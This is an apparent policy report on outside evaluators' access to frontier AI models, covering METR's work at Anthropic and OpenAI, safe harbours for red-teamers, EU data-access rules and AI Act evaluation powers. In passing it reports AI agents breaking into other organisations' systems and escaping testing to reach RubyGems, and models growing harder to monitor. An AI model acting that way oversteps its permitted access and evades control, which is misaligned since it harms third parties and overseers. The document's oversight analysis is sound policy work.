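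Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' private judgement. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but according to Cotra, the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify. If only the evaluator sees the evidence, other researchers can't use it to work out what the standards should be.

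The access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

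The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Whether dependence softens the findings

Only a few companies build frontier models, and any of them can decline to work with an evaluator again without giving a reason. An evaluator who hopes to return therefore has a motive to use milder wording, drop a criticism that the evidence only partly supports, or accept a narrower question. Charnock and colleagues add that close relationships with a developer's staff can have the same effect. They also point out that a developer that decides on reviews case by case may commission them mainly when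 it expects good results, which would make the published findings look too favourable even if every evaluator were honest.

The best direct evidence for this bias comes from a footnote in the OpenAI report. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although the investigators stand by their substantive claims. They were acting partly in the public interest, since they wanted companies to keep sharing information about incidents, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without these considerations.

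METR, however, has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and to the weight the company put on the answers. Three months later METR's staff began their eleven weeks at Anthropic, and in November they again disagreed with the company in public.

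This is good evidence that one developer will tolerate criticism from one evaluator. It is weaker evidence about smaller evaluators, whom a developer could replace more easily, or about companies that have not publicly committed to outside review. Where developers can veto publication, published reviews are also a biased sample, because readers may never hear of the blocked ones. A fairer test would compare invited evaluators with people who need nothing from the company, but those people rarely see the same evidence.

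The developer's formal powers don't predict how much it will remove. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which drew only on its risk report, but it left the text unchanged. It made heavy use of a right to redact the November assessment, which drew on internal research data. The sensitivity of the material may therefore explain the difference better than the contract does.

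### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside frontier companies and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host them, with ongoing access, desks and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues also count Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as general supporters of the idea.

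Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

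A chief executive's announcement probably gives an evaluator little to enforce, so the details of the contract matter. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers on model alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. They also recommend that the developer grant any further request or explain its specific reason for refusing, and that the assessment be continuous, since a company can change its models, its monitoring and its agents' permissions within weeks.

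They recommend that evaluators protect their independence by disclosing conflicts of interest, avoiding significant commercial ties to the developer and accepting no payment that depends on the result. The contract should also include a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and should preserve any right evaluators have to blow the whistle.

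Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for rejecting any others.

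These terms would have improved on the OpenAI contract, which allowed the company to redact any non-public information outside the agreed description of the work, but they might not have changed much in the November assessment. Amodei's proposal, which Charnock and colleagues cite as similar to theirs, allows the company to redact commercially sensitive information, and a developer could classify almost anything about its research methods that way. The evaluators could object to a redaction, but the recommended terms don't provide for an outside arbitrator.

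Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see problems as the staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation is difficult when few people have the expertise, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. Evaluators may also have to wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners face a one-year restriction of this kind.

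Charnock and colleagues use the resident inspectors in banking, nuclear power and meat production to show that the arrangement is workable. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. But those inspectors work under laws that the plant's owner can't opt out of. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to report the most serious unresolved problems to a government body, but they concede that this may be difficult to arrange while developers can refuse to take part.

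### When the evaluator is a government

Government testers in the United States and Britain also depend on consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order disclaims any licensing duty, so a developer that declines may still release its model.

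Officials later placed temporary export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold one back, which makes the choice to accept government testing look less free. A company that turns down the government's testers has to consider what else the government might do, which isn't a concern when it turns down METR. Companies have also pledged to the administration, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic disclosed in October that it had signed the accord.

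The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department but has no statutory right of access to models, so its tests before release depend on what developers agree to provide. If a company refused access, or offered a model with its most important safeguards switched on, the institute could complain and negotiate but could not order the company to do more.

### What voluntary access does well

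Willing parties can agree quickly. METR, Redwood and OpenAI settled their terms just over a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the investigators published 91 pages four weeks after that. Voluntary arrangements can also change during the work. OpenAI tripled the length of the investigation and, at the investigators' request, raised their limit for processing text with its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. Under a contract with a fixed list of entitlements, the investigators might have received only the first, incomplete set of transcripts.

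Trust also helps invited evaluators, who may hear about problems that nobody has written down. Wijk and colleagues describe the OpenAI researchers they spoke to as forthcoming and collaborative. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may withhold or alter what they tell reviewers, partly for legal reasons. Employees would presumably be more guarded if their answers could lead to a fine.

Developers have their own reasons to want faults found early. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach had temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic fixed the gap in its monitoring within a day, without being ordered to. In both countries, developers have repaired safety problems that the government institutes found before release.

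All these examples come from companies that agreed to take part. Taking part exposes a company to legal risk as well as embarrassment, because a court may order it to disclose what its evaluators wrote. A court ordered the US bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessment can therefore put well-intentioned developers at a disadvantage while shielding those that refuse.

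## Legal protection for researchers who test without an invitation

A researcher who tests an AI system without an invitation uses an ordinary account, subject to its terms of service. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot would coach a teenager through a dangerous diet. She signs up, writes as if she were fifteen, and rewords her questions until the safeguards fail, a technique called jailbreaking. She can start without anyone's permission, but by the time the safeguards fail she has probably broken her contract with the developer, and US law may give the developer other claims against her.

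### What an account holder risks

An AI company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and breaking that policy also breaks the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. In their documents, the companies often expressed support for independent research but did not make clear when they would allow a test.

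The most likely penalty is account suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was the artist Reid Southen, whose tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of having an appeals process.

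Losing an account also ends any other work the researcher was doing with the model. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers therefore choose tamer subjects, wait for others to go first, or share findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who were deterred altogether, and they also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so nobody knows how much research the terms prevent.

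A company can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which allows civil claims against anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That helps the student, who only typed questions into a service open to her. But the court did not decide whether a written policy alone can put part of a system off limits. Her position would probably be weaker if she came back under another name after a ban.

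OpenAI described the *New York Times*'s research on its model as hacking when it tried to have the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. Most of the other legal threats that Longpre and colleagues mention arose in computer security and social media.

Criminal prosecution is less likely. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a chatbot's advice on dieting. Some tests can be crimes even with the developer's permission, such as prompting an image model to produce certain kinds of illegal picture.

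#### The copyright route

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. This includes the digital locks on a film, and a developer might argue that it also includes the safeguards on a model. The National Law Review explains that the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

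Security researchers have an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A 2023 petition asked for another to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including bias, but the Copyright Office rejected it in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the harms researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes another official, Suzy Wilson, as saying that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself. The NTIA, a federal agency that the office must consult, had supported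 the exemption.

The Register's reasoning is plausible, since an exemption would not have restored anyone's account. But it would have given researchers a defence in court, while the office's explanation is only something they can cite in an argument. The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024 and last three years, so the next regular decision is due in 2027. A new petition would need better evidence that section 1201 itself hinders lawful research, because the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only when the preponderance of the evidence supports it.

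### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours, which companies would offer voluntarily. Both would cover research into any behaviour the usage policy forbids, so the student's work on dieting advice would qualify even though it has little to do with security.

Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to take or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that she acted in good faith.

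In return for legal protection, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

A company could still make this promise meaningless by deciding for itself who had acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. A researcher could then justify her conduct to a court.

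The legal safe harbour would not stop the company from closing her account, so Longpre and colleagues propose a technical safe harbour, in which the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give each organisation its own access keys, so it could trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in a similar way to share data on social media users. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but offer an appeal, preferably to independent reviewers, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

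Having outsiders approve researchers makes it harder for a company to favour those it likes, but the company could still pick only a few friendly partners. More people can appeal, but only after they have lost their accounts.

### What companies have adopted

The 2025 sequel by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes rules of engagement for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and include a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. If the student's trick worked on several chatbots, she would not have to find the right person at each company.

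After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous, and the word "academic" may exclude an artist or a journalist. At the time, the other companies' safe harbours covered only traditional security problems, such as account break-ins.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged companies to protect people who look for security flaws but had not done the same for AI safety research. A policy that IBM published in February 2025 still defines protected research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability.

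The broadest terms come from HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for outside hackers to report flaws. Its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, published in January 2026, covers AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. It is a template, so it protects researchers only at companies that adopt it. Disputes over good faith also remain difficult, because under its older safe harbour for security research, HackerOne tells the two sides to look to common best practices, which gives a researcher less protection than an independent decision would.

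### A claim to the data itself

For Adan and colleagues, an evaluator's independence includes being able to test a system adversarially without risking their access to it. A safe harbour would let the student keep her account and publish what she found. But she still couldn't find out how many real teenagers ask about dieting or what the chatbot tells them, because the developer holds the conversations and has no duty to share them.

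Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, creates such a duty. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them as very large. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform. *Researchers’ access to data*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, confirms that people at non-profit bodies and associations can qualify.

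Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is open only to vetted researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, adds that they must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that the data must be necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or minors. Researchers outside the EU can also apply.

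An application goes through several steps:

1. The researcher describes the project and the data on a portal run by the Commission.
2. The regulator in her own country, called a Digital Services Coordinator, can give a first opinion. She can also skip this step.
3. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. For most of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
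4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. Article 40(5) gives the platform 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.
5. The platform provides the data. The coordinator can end the access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, as Mondaq explains.

Invited evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate what they would see. Under the European Commission's delegated act, which sets out the detailed rules, the platform may suggest the terms of access, but the coordinator decides them.

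#### The first year of applications

The delegated act took effect at the end of October 2025. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most were for data from social media platforms, on risks such as illegal content, the transparency of advertising, and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained access by then. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a write-up of a talk given on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that there was still no access at that date.

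Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a failed application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts they could not reach through TikTok's research tools, reported content, and internal moderation guidelines. They applied to the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later.

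The researchers' application failed on five of seven grounds. They worked full time at two universities but could not prove that they qualified as vetted researchers, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. The regulator also found too little evidence that they were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. It wanted a fuller justification for the data they requested and a clearer account of what they would publish. They had expected something like a grant application but found a legal procedure under Irish law, so they now advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

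Even with better paperwork, researchers would have to request specific data without knowing what a platform collects, a problem that the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial so far.

#### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025). One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The other two concerned its blue checkmarks and its advertising records. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X's application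 procedures for researchers were full of obstacles.

The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the problems with researchers' access and advertising records. More than seven months after the decision, it accepted X's plan for complying (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X is challenging the fine in court and has complained that the Commission's conditions for viewing the evidence made it difficult to prepare a defence (Brandstätter and Hirst, *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*, 2026).

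The case shows the advantage of a right that a regulator enforces. In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Musk would sue them, according to an *Ars Technica* report cited by Longpre and colleagues. A promise not to sue would have helped them only if X had chosen to make one, whereas the Commission could act without X's consent. But the decision concerned public data, so it doesn't show that a platform would hand over internal records to a vetted researcher. Seven months is also a long wait for anyone studying an election.

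### How far Article 40 reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission had added no other chatbot to its list by mid-October, according to the overview in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

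The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never search the web, and it is unsettled whether researchers can request data on those. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a related system. If it does, the student could apply through her university for figures on how ChatGPT answers minors who ask about dieting, and for evidence on whether OpenAI's safeguards work. Otherwise, she might get only the answers that drew on a search.

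Article 40(12) will probably help researchers who test ChatGPT without an invitation less than it helps those who study X. It gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but as Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024, other people can't see a chatbot's answers the way they can see posts.

Researchers can also use Article 40 to study AI inside a service that the Commission designated earlier. In the first week of the new rules, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read Google's AI-written summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher, but twelve days later Weller said that no application had been approved, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch was still waiting.

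All these requests concern records of how people use a service. An evaluator who wanted the model's internal activations, or a version of the model without safeguards, would have to persuade a coordinator that these counted as data and were necessary for studying a systemic risk. That would require a much broader reading of the law than any of these requests did.

### Impostors

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that their proposed legal safe harbour would depend on what people do, and that anyone who claims it must be able to show afterwards that they followed the rules. Malicious use would remain as illegal as before. They cite Abdo and others, who made a similar proposal for social media in 2022 and argued that it would not enable more misuse than already occurs.

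This works well for the promise not to sue, because an impostor who breaks the rules gets no protection. It works less well for the promise not to suspend. If someone extracts a usable recipe for a pathogen from an account that the company has agreed to leave open, the company can't take the recipe back by later finding bad faith. Longpre and colleagues accept that an exemption from moderation may need review in advance. Disclosure rules help somewhat, since a person who reports nothing loses the protection, but an impostor could report one flaw and keep another secret.

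Vetting deals with this problem better, but it excludes some people. An artist like Southen might have no organisation to vouch for him. The EU's vetting is stricter still, and no one had gained access more than ten months after it began. Platforms had lobbied for strict rules, arguing that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Yet according to Bruns's account of Weller's talk, the same platforms regularly sell such data. Goanta and Iamnitchi defend a high burden of proof even after their own rejection, because the data can expose serious weaknesses in European society.

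Their argument is strongest where a researcher would receive something that customers can't get, such as other people's conversations or a model without its filters. The student testing dieting advice asks for neither. An impostor with an ordinary account can already run the same tests, and suspending her stops someone who meant to report the results.

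## Access that a public authority can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require access to them. Neither invited evaluators nor vetted researchers can order a developer to give them access to the model itself. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models.

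Suppose an American developer sells such a model in the EU and assures the AI Office that the model gives novices no real help with a dangerous pathogen, but the AI Office has reason to doubt this.

### From a letter to an evaluation

The case would probably begin with an information request under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep under the Act and anything else it needs to check compliance. Here it might ask for the results of every pathogen test and the exact version of the model tested. The developer must answer. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

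Suppose the developer replies with a two-page summary stating that its tests found the model gave no meaningful help. The AI Office can't tell from the summary whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. It may invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards, but it can also start an evaluation without one.

*Article 92*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer is meeting its duties, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The AI Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks at EU level, particularly after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it. The pathogen case could qualify on both grounds. Under the second, the AI Office could evaluate the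 model without first requesting information if its concerns were serious enough. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, without having to accuse the developer of anything.

### What the Commission can ask for

To get into the model, the Commission adopts a decision setting out what the developer must provide, how, and by when. The decision also has to give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August. The access may include:

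- queries through an API
- "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction

The list is open-ended, and access can extend to every level that the developer's own employees have, or beyond.

For the pathogen question, the evaluators would most want a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training. The regulation doesn't mention such versions, but employee-level access would cover one if the developer's own safety team uses it. It is unclear whether a developer must build one if none exists.

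The developer must also remove any technical or other constraint that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. The investigators at OpenAI eventually got ten times their original capacity for processing text, but only because OpenAI agreed to raise the limit.

The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the evaluators' pathogen questions could train the model to refuse those questions and few others. But logs also protect the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommended session logs as a defence against theft, and if somebody copied the weights during an unlogged evaluation, the developer would have less evidence of who did it. The Commission could reduce this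 risk by keeping its own logs that the developer can't see, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

The main limit on the Commission's power is that the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission would have a weak case for demanding weights for a fairness audit that needs only a model's outputs. A developer might also argue that the Commission's list goes further than Article 92, which mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". That argument would probably fail because the quoted phrase is broad, but a reluctant company could still raise it in court.

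The regulation sets no standard period for providing access. A developer can ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

The Commission can use Article 91 to ask for documents on who approved a model's release and why, which access to the model doesn't reveal. It also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

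### Who the Commission can send

The Commission can run the evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose them from a list drawn up after an open call, hire them through public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most of them work in academia.

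Experts must be independent of every AI developer, including those not under evaluation. In judging this, the Commission has to consider:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a developer
- whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before
- whether the expert has had contracts with the developer concerned, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months

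For the pathogen case, the Commission might want to use SecureBio, which Anthropic named in October 2026 as one of its outside evaluators. The Commission would have to take any contract between SecureBio and Anthropic into account, even though the imagined developer is a different company, but such a contract would not automatically disqualify SecureBio.

The Commission therefore has to decide how strictly to treat evaluators' contracts with developers. If any recent contract is disqualifying, it excludes most of the people who have tested frontier models with access to their internals, since they have usually done so by agreement with a developer. METR would be ineligible until at least a year after its work for Anthropic ended. If the Commission is lenient, it may appoint evaluators who hope for more work from the industry. Academics on the panel may have fewer ties to developers, but fewer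 of them are likely to have worked with a closed model's internals.

The regulation doesn't explain why earlier work for the Commission counts. One plausible reason is that an expert who relies on repeat appointments may be reluctant to disappoint the Commission, just as METR has reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

If the developer thinks an expert fails the criteria, it can submit reasoned observations. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails them. For example, if the developer showed that an expert had advised a rival eight months earlier, the Commission would have to weigh that but could still keep the expert. The Commission may also end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert's security measures lapse. The regulation doesn't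 suspend the evaluation while the developer objects, so a company can't delay it by objecting to each appointment.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

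Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they handle external safety recommendations. Not every developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

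Over the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission sent further questions, which Uuk (2026) lists in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

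As of early December, there appears to be no public report of an evaluation under Article 92. An open letter from three civil-society groups, which Uuk summarises in the same newsletter, urged the EU to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the signatories didn't know of any evaluation either. One could still be under way, since Article 92 doesn't oblige the Commission to announce it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". The information requests support his claim, but they don't show that the Commission has used its power to access a model.

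#### Thirty-six people

Part of the criticism concerns staffing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). At the end of July, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may overlap, so adding them together could count some people twice.

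METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. By that rough measure, the unit's 36 people could run about fourteen such assessments at once, but only if they had the right skills and did nothing else. They also have to read documents from dozens of companies. Computing power could be another constraint, since even the short investigation at OpenAI depended on free use of the company's model.

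Brando Benifei led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act. He told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He had also complained that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Uuk, of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. The open letter adds that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

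The self-declarations have already failed at least once. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

The Commission can reasonably defend its pace. Three weeks is quick for a first formal step, and a careful record of requests and inadequate answers would help it in court. But Article 92 allowed it to investigate systemic risk without waiting for those answers. It may have hesitated partly because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the models involved.

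### A model that never leaves the company

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses "internal deployment" to mean making a model available only within the company that developed it. A developer could use such a model for months to write code or run experiments without selling it.

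The case against coverage starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model reaches the EU market when its developer first makes it available there in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits a planned field trial better than a laboratory test from which the model escapes. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Act doesn't cover testing because of the research exemption.

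The argument that the Act covers internal models depends on what the company does with them. In *Are you a GPAI model provider*, another law firm, Weil, reads the Act's recital 97 and the Commission's guidance as excluding purely internal use only if the company could supply its products and services without the model and nobody's rights are affected. A research model that helps build the company's next commercial model could fail the first condition. One that breaks into another company's systems could fail the second, particularly if it accesses personal data. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering internal deployment, but considers the scientific research exemption a complicated obstacle. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just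 because it stays in-house.

The Commission told Soares that developers have these duties throughout a model's life, from the start of the main training run until the company retires the model. If the developer later sells the model, the AI Office can look back at how the company tested it, but the Commission's view is harder to apply to a model that the company never intends to sell. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

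The AI Office may sometimes be able to avoid the question. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. If Sol was on the EU market, the Commission could demand access to it and study how it behaves in the same kind of test. But the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Studying Sol would also not cover the model that caused most of the damage.

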